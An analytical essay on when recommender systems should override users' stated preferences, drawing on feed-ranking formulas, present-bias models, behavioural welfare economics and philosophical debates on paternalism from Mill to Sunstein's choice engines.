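# When Recommender Systems Should Override What Users Say They Want

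## What it means to override a stated preference

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a much larger stock and ranks them. The items may be videos, posts, songs, news stories, products or jobs. Unlike a search engine, a recommender mostly works without a query, so it needs other evidence of what the person wants. It can use what people say, what they do, or an estimate of what is good for them, and these would often lead it to pick different items. The same conflict arises with AI agents, which are programs that shop, book or read on someone's behalf from a written instruction. In both cases, the question is when a system that aims at people's welfare should do as they say and when it may override them. The question is harder to answer because people's preferences often change.

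Suppose a video app user asks for more science and fewer celebrity clips, but when the app shows her both, she watches the celebrity clips to the end. Her request is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want, whether in words, a setting, a survey answer, a button such as "not interested" or an instruction to an agent. Her revealed preference is what an observer infers from her viewing record, which suggests she wants something other than what she asked for. Her reflective preference is what she wants after considering her goals and how she wants to spend her time, and it may match her request, her viewing or neither. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her. Philosophers and economists dispute whether that is the same as getting what she prefers.

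### How a feed gets its order

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes, in simplified form, the design that most commercial recommenders share. The operator first removes items that break its rules. A fast, coarse step then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user. A slower step scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring ones become the feed. Many systems finally compare the leading items with one another, for instance to keep one topic from filling the screen.

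The scoring step matters most here. A model that has learned from past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to respond to this item in various ways, such as clicking, liking, replying or sharing. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + … + other signals

The other signals include the credibility of a source. Most of the predictions are about engagement, which Stray and colleagues define as behaviour that occurs in normal use and that designers think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. That definition leaves open how strong the correlation is and who gets the value.

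The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its feed, so the weights it gives to different kinds of engagement are unusually easy to see. X says it draws posts from accounts the user follows and from a global pool, and uses one model to predict engagement with all of them. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported the weights for August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post on the same code, the model makes about sixty predictions for each post, and each second of expected viewing adds 0.004. The weights for actions multiply their predicted probabilities, not counts. People copy links much less often than they tap "like", and the larger weight partly makes up for that, so the weights alone don't show how much X values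 each action.

### Where words come in, and how much they count

Users can tell a recommender system what they want in several ways. The most direct is through settings. X, for example, looks up the topics a user follows, among other information, before ranking. Some services collect ratings. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks how satisfied they were with past recommendations. These surveys reach a very small share of users, so companies commonly train a second model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

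When Twitter first released its formula in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* that predicted negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet", had a high weight. He welcomed this because users could improve their feeds by spending some time using the button. He also welcomed the apparent absence of any term for lingering over a post, since such a term would favour material that people cannot help staring at. The August 2026 code includes a term for lingering, but it also keeps a heavy penalty for "not interested". In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code, a user called Mick puts that penalty at −43.2 in August and −55.72 in a later release.

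Under the August weights, the score has a term for the "not interested" button but none for the request of the user who asked for science. In an example with invented numbers, the model predicts that she will watch a celebrity clip for 60 seconds and a science video for 15, and that each other response is equally likely for both. The clip ranks first by 45 × 0.004 = 0.18 points. If the model also predicted that she was just 0.42 percentage points more likely to press "not interested" on the clip, the penalty (43.2 × 0.0042) would cancel this lead. But the model predicts future presses partly from her history of watching clips to the end. How much a single press would change that prediction depends on the trained model and can't be determined from the weights alone.

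Stated wishes have little influence on recommenders in large part because they are scarce, not only because companies give them little weight. Stray and colleagues report that most people never use a recommender's controls. Many do not know the controls exist, find them hard to use, or see no point in them. Behavioural data is more plentiful than survey answers by many orders of magnitude. Stated wishes can also be ambiguous. A request for "less football" does not specify whether it covers a player's political protest, or whether it applies only tonight or permanently. Users may not notice whether a control works. In one experiment that Stray and colleagues describe, people reported more satisfaction with a system that had controls, although the controls had random effects.

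Recommender research has paid little attention to what users say they want. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a news recommender intended to let readers declare their interests. Commercial services commonly offer this, but its developers found no research paper on news recommendation that used declared interests as a signal. They ended up ranking articles separately by topic and by clicks, then merging the two rankings with no established way to weight them. Few standard offline tests measure whether a system has honoured what the reader asked for. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, by Said, Pera and Ekstrand, makes the broader criticism that the field treats behaviour as truth.

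Stated preferences can still be informative. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared guesses by members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, about how they would rate a film with the system's own signals. A single guess predicted the later rating better than all the signals combined, and adding it to them cut the prediction error by a quarter. Members left most of the prompts unanswered, however, so these guesses are scarce. Ratings are also statements, so the result shows that people's statements predict their later statements, not what they will watch. The user in the example might rate every science video highly and still watch the clips.

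### Three things to follow and two kinds of override

A system can follow what users say, what they do, or an estimate of their welfare, but what they do is ambiguous evidence of what they want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that clicks and views mix quick reactions with considered judgement, and that the quick reactions are more frequent and easier to predict. A model optimised for accurate prediction will therefore give them more weight. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the user and her clips well. To infer what she wants from what she does, a platform needs a theory of why she does it. Kleinberg and colleagues have formalised this difficulty as the "inversion problem".

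Welfare is even harder to infer from what users do on a screen. Stray and colleagues find little agreement on how to define well-being and consider long-term well-being a major open problem for recommenders. In practice, designers would have to estimate welfare from indirect evidence, such as survey answers about life satisfaction or studies linking a type of content to harm in a type of person.

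A recommender system overrides a user's stated preference by behaviour when it ranks items by what she does instead of what she says she wants. It overrides her preference for welfare when it ranks them by its estimate of what is good for her. Both may produce the same screen. An app that puts clips first despite her stated preference could be doing so because she finishes them, which is an override by behaviour, or because it estimates that she needs light relief after work, which is an override for welfare. These call for different objections. A critic can argue that finishing a clip is poor evidence of wanting more. If the override is for welfare, the critic can argue instead that the estimate is wrong, or that her evenings are not the company's business even if the estimate is right.

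Stray and colleagues give a harder case of overriding a stated preference for the sake of the user's welfare. Suppose a platform can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, for the platform to thwart that person's expressed wish to see the videos.

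A feed that ranks by engagement already overrides stated preferences whenever a user's habits conflict with their words and the habits weigh more. The view that a system should never override anyone may be morally defensible, but it does not describe current feeds. Some evidence suggests that words and habits often conflict. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into the "For You" feed if they conflicted with a user's values than if they matched them. This shows that engagement is a poor stand-in for what users say they care about. It does not show that X overrode their requests, because a value is not a request, and someone can value humility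 and still want to read boastful posts.

Designers can include stated preferences as a separate term in the ranking score. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets users write requests in ordinary language, estimates how well each item would satisfy the request, and adds that estimate to the score with a weight that sets the trade-off between stated and revealed preference. The platform or the user could choose the weight. Once such a term is possible, leaving it out amounts to setting its weight at zero, which is also a decision about how much to defer to users. It also matters when stated preferences enter the ranking process. The tool in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reorders a Twitter feed by the values its user picks, but only after the platform's engagement filter has selected the posts, so it cannot restore a science video that the filter dropped.

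### When words, behaviour and welfare would agree

The conflict would vanish if people were as simple textbook models of choice describe them. Write *a* ≽ *b* for "she likes *a* at least as much as *b*". The textbook case then makes five assumptions about her preferences:

- They are complete. For any two items, *a* ≽ *b* or *b* ≽ *a* (or both, if she is indifferent), so she always has a view.
- They are consistent. If *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c*.
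- They are the same under every frame. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as wording, order or timing, that changes the choice without changing the options.
- They are the same over time. What she wants on Sunday for Monday night is what she wants on Monday night.
- The system does not touch them. Nothing the app has shown her changes what she likes.

In general, her choice from a set of items *S* could depend on the frame *f*, the time *t* and the history of recommendations *h*, so we write it as *c*(*S*, *f*, *t*, *h*). Under the last three assumptions, it doesn't depend on *f*, *t* or *h*, and we can write it as *c*(*S*). The first two ensure that *c*(*S*) is an item she likes at least as much as any other in the set. It then makes no difference whether the app asks her or watches her, provided that she answers honestly and knows what the items are. Conclusions about her welfare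 also require the premise that what she prefers is better for her, and a person could meet all five conditions and still prefer something that is worse for her.

Said and colleagues list "preferences are stable" among the standing assumptions of recommender research. They would instead assume that preferences are noisy and depend on context. The evidence against stability concerns four failures.

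The user's answer may depend on how she is asked. She might choose the science video when she sees the two side by side but rate the clip higher when she rates each alone. That would be a preference reversal, in which someone prefers A to B when asked in one way or at one time, and B to A when asked in another way or at another time. Measuring behaviour instead does not avoid this problem. Stray and colleagues note that the wording of a survey can change its results significantly, and that the time people spend on an item varies with whether they clicked on it first in a list.

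What a user says she wants may depend on when she is asked. On Sunday she plans a week of science videos, but at eleven on Monday night she wants a short clip. The usual explanation is present bias, the extra weight that people give to what happens now. She may mean both answers, and neither has to be a mistake or a misreport.

A user's stated preference may depend on the default, the option that takes effect if she does nothing. A default is one way of framing a choice, but it deserves separate treatment in recommenders because most users leave the controls alone. They get the settings the company chose, and their inaction is weak evidence that they want those settings. Defaults may matter most when a user has no settled preference, since she then has little reason to change the setting.

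Finally, recommendations may change what a user says she wants. After a month of clips, she might sincerely ask for clips. Her words and behaviour would then agree, but only because the app had shifted her preferences, so the agreement would be poor evidence that the app had served her well. Several simulations produce such shifts, but Stray and colleagues call the empirical evidence mixed.

### Soft and hard paternalism

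Paternalism means acting against or around a person's choice for that person's own good. An override for welfare fits this definition, but an override by behaviour fits only if the operator intends to benefit the user. A company that ranks clips first because attention earns money is not acting paternalistically.

Philosophers divide paternalism by the quality of the choice it sets aside. It is soft if the choice was not informed or not voluntary, and hard if it was both. Suppose the user asked for fewer celebrity clips because she misread a menu, and the app works this out and keeps showing them for her sake. That is soft paternalism. If she understood the setting, thought about her evenings and meant what she asked, the same act is hard paternalism. (Some writers use "soft" for gentle methods such as nudges. That is a different distinction, and a gentle nudge can be hard paternalism in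 the sense used here.)

Withholding the dieting videos is soft paternalism if an illness has undermined the person's capacity to choose, and that is much easier to defend than overruling an informed adult. But the platform only infers the illness, so it may be unable to tell the two cases apart. If the inference is wrong, the platform has overruled an informed adult while believing that the person's judgment was impaired.

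Unstable preferences make it harder to tell whether a request was voluntary, because the user might have asked for something else under a different wording or an hour later. If a choice is voluntary only when it would stay the same however the options were framed, hardly any tap on a phone qualifies, and soft paternalism permits nearly everything that hard paternalism would. A weaker standard requires only that nobody forced or deceived the user. Under that standard, her Sunday request and her choice of clip on Monday are equally voluntary, and the system still needs a reason to follow one over the other.

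## How welfare economics judges choices that conflict

Welfare economists ask whether a change makes people better off, and they usually answer by looking at what people choose. If someone takes *a* when she could have had *b*, they infer that she prefers *a*, and from that preference that she is better off with it. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, takes three premises behind this inference from the economist Douglas Bernheim: people are the best judges of their own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern those judgements, and preferences guide choices. Sunstein adds that none of the three is self-evident and that all of them might be false.

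Recommender research relies on the same inference. *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* describes the field's traditional task, "finding good items" for a user, as conceptually close to revealed preference.

Inconsistent choices can undermine either the step from choice to preference or the step from preference to welfare. The first step fails if the user picks whichever video the app lists first, because her choices imply opposite preferences when the order changes. It also fails if she taps a thumbnail by mistake, though she may have a stable preference that the tap did not express. The second step fails if her preferences shift. Her choices before and after a month of clips may each show what she wanted at the time, but they give two different standards for judging her welfare. Economists disagree about which step fails under present bias. Some think she fails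 to act on her preference in the moment, while others think what she wants changes between Sunday and Monday night.

### A worked example of present bias

Suppose the user will watch one video on Monday night. A documentary gives her 4 units of benefit while she watches and 8 later, perhaps because she remembers it and talks about it. A clip gives her 10 while she watches and nothing later. In the standard model of present bias, a person values an option at time *t* as

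u(*t*) + β × [δ u(*t*+1) + δ² u(*t*+2) + …]

Here δ is the ordinary discount for each period of delay, and β is an extra discount on everything in the future. To keep the numbers simple, let δ be 1 and β be 0.6.

| When she chooses | Documentary | Clip |
|---|---|---|
| On the night | 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 | 10 |
| A day ahead | 0.6 × (4 + 8) = 7.2 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

On Sunday she picks the documentary, but on Monday she picks the clip, even though she has learned nothing new and the videos are the same. Her choice changes because the 0.6 applies to every benefit on Sunday, which doesn't affect the comparison, but only to the documentary's later benefit on Monday.

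Present bias does not always produce a reversal. Call the documentary's later benefit *L*. On Sunday she picks the documentary if 4 + *L* is more than 10, so *L* must be more than 6. On Monday she picks it if 4 + 0.6*L* is more than 10, so *L* must be more than 10. If *L* is below 6 she picks the clip both times, if it is above 10 she picks the documentary both times, and she reverses her choice only if it is between the two. The app observes only her request on Sunday and her tap on Monday, not *L* or the 0.6.

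### Counting only the choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the guide to welfare and accept that it sometimes gives no answer. Under their criterion, *x* is better than *y* for a person only if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. They describe each situation by the set of options *S* and an "ancillary condition" *d*, which is their term for a frame and includes the time of the choice. Then

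*x* P\* *y* if *y* ∉ *c*(*S*, *d*) for every situation (*S*, *d*) in which *S* contains both *x* and *y*

When both are available, the user chooses the clip on Monday and the documentary on Sunday, so neither is better than the other under this criterion.

The criterion can still rule out some options. If the app adds a repeat that gives her 3 now and 2 later, the repeat scores 4.2 on the night and 3 a day ahead. It loses to both videos both times, so serving it in place of either would make her worse off. The documentary and the clip stay unranked only while *L* is between 6 and 10. If β were 0.9, that range would shrink to between 6 and about 6.7, and with no present bias it would vanish. Bernheim and Rangel prove a general version of this: as inconsistencies get smaller, their criterion approaches the ordinary one. They also prove that its rankings never form a cycle and that no other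 criterion can rank more options without overruling some choice. The criterion is much less useful over long horizons. They concede that if the periods are days and β is noticeably below 1, it may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

Bernheim and Rangel keep the circumstances of a choice separate from the options, because otherwise a user's own choices could not guide anyone who acts for her. Suppose "the documentary, chosen on Sunday" and "the documentary, chosen on Monday" counted as different options. The user would then never have contradicted herself. But once the app decides, the options would become "the documentary, chosen by the app" and "the clip, chosen by the app", and she has never chosen between those.

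To rank the two videos, an analyst has to discard one of her choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this if she misperceived the options or their consequences because her attention, memory, forecasting or learning failed. They call such a choice a mistake if she chooses differently under better conditions. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who knows that traffic comes from the right but looks only left before stepping into the road. This choice isn't evidence that the visitor wants to walk in front of a car. They treat addiction similarly, citing neuroscience to argue that cues associated with a drug distort the brain's forecasts of reward, so an analyst should rely on choices the person makes away from those cues.

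By this standard, neither of the user's choices is a mistake, because she knew what both videos were on both days. If autoplay had started the clip before she saw that the documentary was available, an analyst could discard Monday's choice, but present bias alone does not justify doing so. Bernheim and Rangel describe one camp that would discard the choice made in the moment, because distance protects people from lapses of self-control, and another that would discard the choice made ahead, because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. They say that choice patterns alone cannot show which camp is right.

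In practice, the analyst decides which choices to exclude, and for a commercial feed the analyst works for the company that runs it. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to disclose these exclusions and base them on evidence about how the person processed information. A critic can then put an excluded choice back and see whether the conclusion changes.

Asking the user which of her choices should count would not settle the conflict. She would have to answer before Monday night, away from the clip, so she would be answering from the same standpoint as when she made her Sunday choice, which is hardly neutral between the two. If she later acted against her answer, someone would have to ask whether the answer or the later action counted, and Bernheim and Rangel see no logical place to stop. A settings page that offers "follow my plans" or "follow my taps" therefore collects one more stated preference.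 There may be good moral reasons to defer to that preference, but it does not show which choice was right.

### Dropping the extra weight on the present

Many economists who use the present-bias model resolve the conflict with the long-run criterion. They treat β as a distortion and calculate welfare without it. The documentary is then worth 4 + 8 = 12 and the clip 10, so the documentary is better.

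In this example the criterion must agree with the Sunday choice, because on Sunday the 0.6 multiplies everything and drops out. Adopting it means deciding to count Sunday's choice and disregard Monday's. The model doesn't require this, since an analyst could just as easily keep the 0.6 and judge the clip better by 10 to 8.8.

Bernheim and Rangel partly defend the long-run view. Suppose an analyst ignores decisions that people make in stages, because these mix several standpoints, and counts only those made all at once. For someone spreading a sum of money over many periods, the best plan is then the one she would choose at the very start. If the first period is short, this plan is close to what the long-run criterion recommends. But the proof requires that she can shift spending smoothly between periods, and someone choosing between two videos can't make gradual shifts. She makes Sunday's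 and Monday's choices each all at once, so the analyst counts both, and they still conflict.

By Tuesday the clip has no value left for her, while the documentary would still have had 8 units left, so she may well regret her choice. But nobody can choose on Tuesday what to watch on Monday. Bernheim and Rangel point out that, for this reason, assumptions about how people weigh their own past are arguably untestable. A survey that asks whether a video was worth her time captures her regret, but only as a statement, so an analyst who relies purely on choices has to leave it out.

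### Learning from people whom the frame does not sway

The criteria so far require knowing what one person would choose in more than one situation, but companies often observe each person in only one. Goldin and Reck designed a method for that case in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020). It starts from the people who would choose the same way under every frame.

Goldin and Reck's running example is an internet company that wants permission to use customers' data for advertising. Suppose 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Each customer sees one version at random. Goldin and Reck assume that the default does not change what anyone wants, that it pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, and that people who would choose the same thing under both versions want what they choose. The 40% who opt in would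 then also have given permission under the other version, and the 35% who opt out would have withheld it either way. The remaining 25% follow the default. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 40/75, or about 53%, prefer to give permission.

Extending that figure to all customers also requires assuming that whether the frame sways a person is unrelated to what that person prefers. Goldin and Reck call this assumption consistency independence. If *q* is the share of swayed customers who would rather give permission, the share of all customers who would rather give it is 0.40 + 0.25*q*. Under consistency independence, *q* is 53%. Without it, *q* could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the share of all customers anywhere from 40% to 65%. A majority prefers to give permission only if *q* is above 40%.

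Goldin and Reck expect the assumption to fail in many applications. Education might make people both less susceptible to defaults and less willing to share their data. Or customers with a lot at stake might be more likely to resist the default, and those who prefer one option might have more at stake than those who prefer the other. As a partial remedy, they suggest comparing people who are alike in observable ways, or finding something that makes people more susceptible without changing what they want, such as time pressure. They apply the method to enrolment in workplace pensions.

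They also count the time of a choice as a possible frame, so the method should apply to the two videos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of users pick the documentary on the night and 70% pick it a day ahead. Then 30% always choose the documentary, 30% always choose the clip, and 40% switch, including the user in the example. The consistent users split evenly, but applying that 50% to the whole group would be wrong on either view of present bias. If the long-run criterion is right, all the switchers are better off with the documentary they chose ahead, and the true share is 70%. If the choice in the moment is the right guide, the true share is 30%. The consistent users' choices therefore don't show what is best for the switchers, so the method doesn't settle which video is better for the user in the example.

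The method can also miss a bias. Suppose the app randomizes which video it lists first, but only at night. Users who pick the clip in both layouts count as consistent, so an analyst would conclude that they prefer it, even though some would have chosen the documentary on Sunday. Goldin and Reck give a similar example, using defaults instead of layouts, and note that traditional revealed preference analysis has the same problem.

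### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Many behavioural economists assume that a consistent preference lies beneath a person's inconsistent choices and that a good enough analysis could recover it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this assumption has no basis. "Preference purification" means treating inconsistent choices as errors and working out what the person would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, describe the error-free decision as one made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues say this pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that behavioural economists have never explained how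 that agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but no limits on his intelligence, memory, information or willpower. He would know exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine a single ranking. If they don't, he can take whichever food is at the front without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. A defender of purification could insist that a rational being must have a complete ranking. But SuperReasoner would then have to make one up, and that would hardly be something Joe had wanted all along.

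Infante and colleagues also reject the idea that the inner agent is System 2, psychologists' term for slow, reflective thinking. System 2 evolved later than automatic thinking and seems largely to support it, so there is no obvious reason to expect System 2 alone to produce a full set of consistent preferences.

They do accept that people make mistakes. Someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. No such ranking exists for cake and fruit, or for the two videos. Perfect self-control would not settle the user's case either. It would let her act on her judgement, but on Monday night she judges, with the 0.6 included, that the clip is better. An analyst who says that self-control would lead her to the documentary has already decided that her Sunday judgement is the real one.

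They also criticise the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who does not think that welfare consists of satisfying preferences. As they describe his position, preferences are evidence about welfare, and good evidence when people are well informed and judging their own interests. When people aren't, analysts should try to remove the distortions. Hausman disputed the critique in a published reply, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accepted in *‘On the Econ within’* that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. His view does seem less exposed to their objection, because someone who treats choices as evidence need only believe that some are worse evidence than others, not that a perfect set of preferences exists. But to say which choices are worse evidence, he needs an independent idea of what is good for the person, and in the video example the analyst has only the person's two choices.

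Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purification requires only the structural kind, it needs no inner reasoner. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't help to choose between the videos, because the user could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either the Sunday choice or the Monday one.

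Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, replied to a later version of the critique, which appears in Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage*. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden says Bernheim's defence is that he and Rangel correct only errors of "fact or logic" and leave alone people's direct judgements about what they value. In Bernheim's example, Norma chooses a yellow box because she wrongly remembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked, she would have taken the red box, which contains apples. Sugden does not dispute that this is a mistake.

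Bernheim and Sugden disagree about a harder case. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value the same investment under two descriptions, one giving the final payout and the other the rate of return. When people who misunderstood compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the value based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that the descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other, and that ordinary people don't value an investment by working out its cash flow and discounting it. Bernheim's argument seems stronger. A person who can't turn a rate of return into an amount of money doesn't know what she would be getting, so she lacks knowledge rather than having a different taste. But the user with her two videos has no such gap in her knowledge, so Bernheim's defence gives an analyst no reason to correct her.

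Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, also concludes that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can be defended. In Sugden's account, Thoma takes a person's underlying preferences to be those they would reach by ideal, well-informed reasoning from their current concerns. Sugden replies that these concerns may also vary with context. A user may care about learning on Sunday and about rest on Monday, and may be right about themselves both times.

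Sugden grants that Bernheim and Rangel do not rely on an inner agent if all they do is leave options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict. His objection is stronger against the long-run criterion, because anyone who applies it to the user calls one of her two informed choices wrong without identifying a fact she missed.

### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden would instead stop judging outcomes by preferences. He thinks economists should advise citizens about which arrangements serve their interests, rather than advise a planner about what is good for them. In his view, having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not that person's choices are consistent. He compares this to choosing a pension plan at thirty. A thirty-year-old can tell that a larger pension would be better without knowing whether they will spend it on a cruise, on care or on a home for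 stray dogs.

Applied to the app, the criterion concerns which videos the user can get, regardless of which one she watches. Blocking the clip takes an opportunity away. Ranking the documentary below thousands of other items does much the same in practice, even though it is still in the catalogue. But if both videos are one tap away, the criterion gives no reason to rank one above the other. This makes it a weak standard for a recommender system, which works mostly by ranking items.

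Sugden would allow some correction of people's errors, provided they acknowledge making them. Most consumers would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator that made the important clauses stand out. Sunstein supports fuel economy rules for cars partly because he thinks buyers neglect fuel costs. Sugden replies that buyers may not believe they neglect these costs, and that his own kind of argument can support the rules only if they agree that they do.

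The user might well agree that she has a problem. On Sunday she might ask the app to lock the clips on Monday night, which would give her one more option on Sunday and one fewer on Monday. Whether the lock increases her opportunity depends on which day's options the analyst counts, so counting options doesn't resolve the original conflict. Sugden concedes that he says relatively little in his book about self-control problems that people acknowledge, beyond expressing a "perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are.

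### The missing account in recommender research

Most recommender researchers have not engaged with these disputes. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. Researchers commonly say that a recommender estimates what users prefer and uses the estimate to find good items for them. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this is also a moral justification, because it measures users' welfare by how well their preferences are satisfied. They consider the justification defective because most of the research contains no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare, only vague references to economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They doubt that recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and they outline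 an interdisciplinary programme to supply the missing theory.

The video example supports their doubt. A typical viewing log records what the user tapped on Monday nights but not what she would have chosen on Sundays. An analyst who applied Bernheim and Rangel's criterion to that log alone would find that she never picks the documentary when the clip is available, and would conclude that the clip is better for her. The analyst would miss the conflict only because the log omits her Sunday choice. To detect it, the company would have to let her choose both in advance and in the moment, and record both choices.

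## Arguments for and against paternalism by machine

When a user's choices on Sunday and Monday conflict and her viewing record can't show which serves her better, the app still has to choose what to put at the top of her feed. Philosophers and economists have long argued about when anyone may make such a decision for another adult. Most of them were writing about governments and employers, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to software.

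### Mill's two grounds for deference

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. He held that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason, though others may advise or plead with her.

Mill opposed such interference on two grounds. First, a person cares more about her own well-being than almost anyone else does, and she knows her circumstances far better. Outsiders rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit her case, so their interference will usually make things worse. Second, choosing has value even when the choice is bad. People develop judgement by using it, much as they develop muscles, and Mill thought this development was part of living well. Interference therefore takes away a chance to develop judgement, even if it gets the person a better result.

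Mill's first ground for trusting people's choices, that they know their own interests best, is a factual claim and can be false. It is also ambiguous when preferences change. On Sunday the user has a clearer view of what she wants from the week, while on Monday night she knows how tired she is. If her choices on the two days differ, the app can't determine from Mill's claim which one to trust.

The second ground requires that the person actually chose, even if her preferences aren't stable. Mill wrote that someone who acts merely from custom makes no choice, and letting autoplay run takes about as little judgement. Planning a week of viewing takes more, so the app has a reason to follow her Sunday request even if the documentary is no better for her than the clip. But if she looks at both videos on Monday and decides she would rather have the clip, she has used her judgement again, and the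 app has the same reason to show her the clip.

Mill allowed a bystander to pull back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection. A defender of overrides could say that a user two hours into late-night scrolling is in such a state, and perhaps some users are. But an app nearly always has time to show a warning, and the user was not in that state when making the Sunday request, so Mill's exception gives no reason to override it.

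### Arranging options without removing them

Thaler and Sunstein proposed a compromise in 2003, which they called libertarian paternalism. Their argument has four premises:

1. Someone has to arrange the options, and the arrangement will influence what people choose.
2. People often have no well-formed preference for the arrangement to leave undisturbed.
3. The person arranging the options can tell which arrangement would leave people better off, as judged by themselves.
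4. Anyone who wants something else can still get it easily and cheaply.

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) say that some form of paternalism is unavoidable when people's preferences are unclear and their choices are influenced by how the options are presented. They conclude that whoever arranges the options should use the arrangement that leaves people better off.

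The first premise holds for a feed, which must have some order, but it shows only that influence is unavoidable. Thaler and Sunstein contrast helpful arrangements with ones that make people sick, obese or otherwise worse off. A recommender often has another option, doing what the user asked. That would also influence her, but nobody would be replacing her view of her own good with theirs. The argument is therefore strong when a user has said nothing, but much weaker as a reason to override a stated preference.

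"As judged by themselves" is also ambiguous. The user would approve on Sunday of an app that put documentaries first, but she might resent it on Monday night. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is the choice she would make without error, which revives the dispute about whether such an idealised chooser would have one consistent ranking. Asking her afterwards is more practical, but the app may have influenced her answer. She might be equally glad after a month of documentaries or a month of clips, and then both arrangements would pass the test.

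Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the design, because a clip ranked below thousands of others is not easy to reach. An easy opt-out also protects only the people who use it, and most people leave a recommender's controls alone.

### Removing options

Some writers think nudges are too weak. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, calls these writers coercive paternalists and says they believe behavioural research undermines Mill's principle. The philosopher Sarah Conly made the best-known case in *Against Autonomy* (2012). She argues that people predictably choose means that defeat their own ends. A smoker may value a long life and smoke anyway, and more information often doesn't help. If the law makes her stop, it serves a goal she already has. Conly adds that respecting people doesn't require overestimating how well they choose.

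She sets four conditions for removing an option. The activity must actually conflict with people's long-term ends, and the measure must work, have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be at least as efficient as any alternative. She thinks a ban on cigarettes meets all four.

Bans on videos have more trouble with the third condition, because people differ. In the earlier example, a clip gave the user 10 units of benefit on the night, and a documentary gave 4 on the night and *L* later. Now suppose that *L* varies evenly between 0 and 12 across users, and use the long-run criterion, which counts later benefits in full and so favours the paternalist. Removing the clip changes each group's welfare as follows:

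| Later benefit *L* | Share of users | What they would watch on Monday | Average effect of removing the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 1/2 | Clip | −3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1/3 | Clip, having planned the documentary | +2 |
| Above 10 | 1/6 | Documentary | 0 |

The average effect is −1.5 + 0.67, a loss of about 0.83 units per user. The ban helps the people it is meant for but hurts a larger group who simply like clips. If the app could remove the clip for the middle group alone, the average would become a gain of 0.67. These numbers are invented, and a more harmful product would give a different answer, but the example shows why supporters of paternalism have become interested in machines that can tell one person from another.

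### Choice engines

Sunstein (2024) makes the main proposal of this kind in *Brave New World?*. He defines a "choice engine" as a tool, usually online, that uses some information about a person to recommend what to choose. He begins with evidence that uniform measures often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and participants in one large sample would have paid about $1 on average not to see them. A measure can therefore change average behaviour as intended and still reduce welfare.

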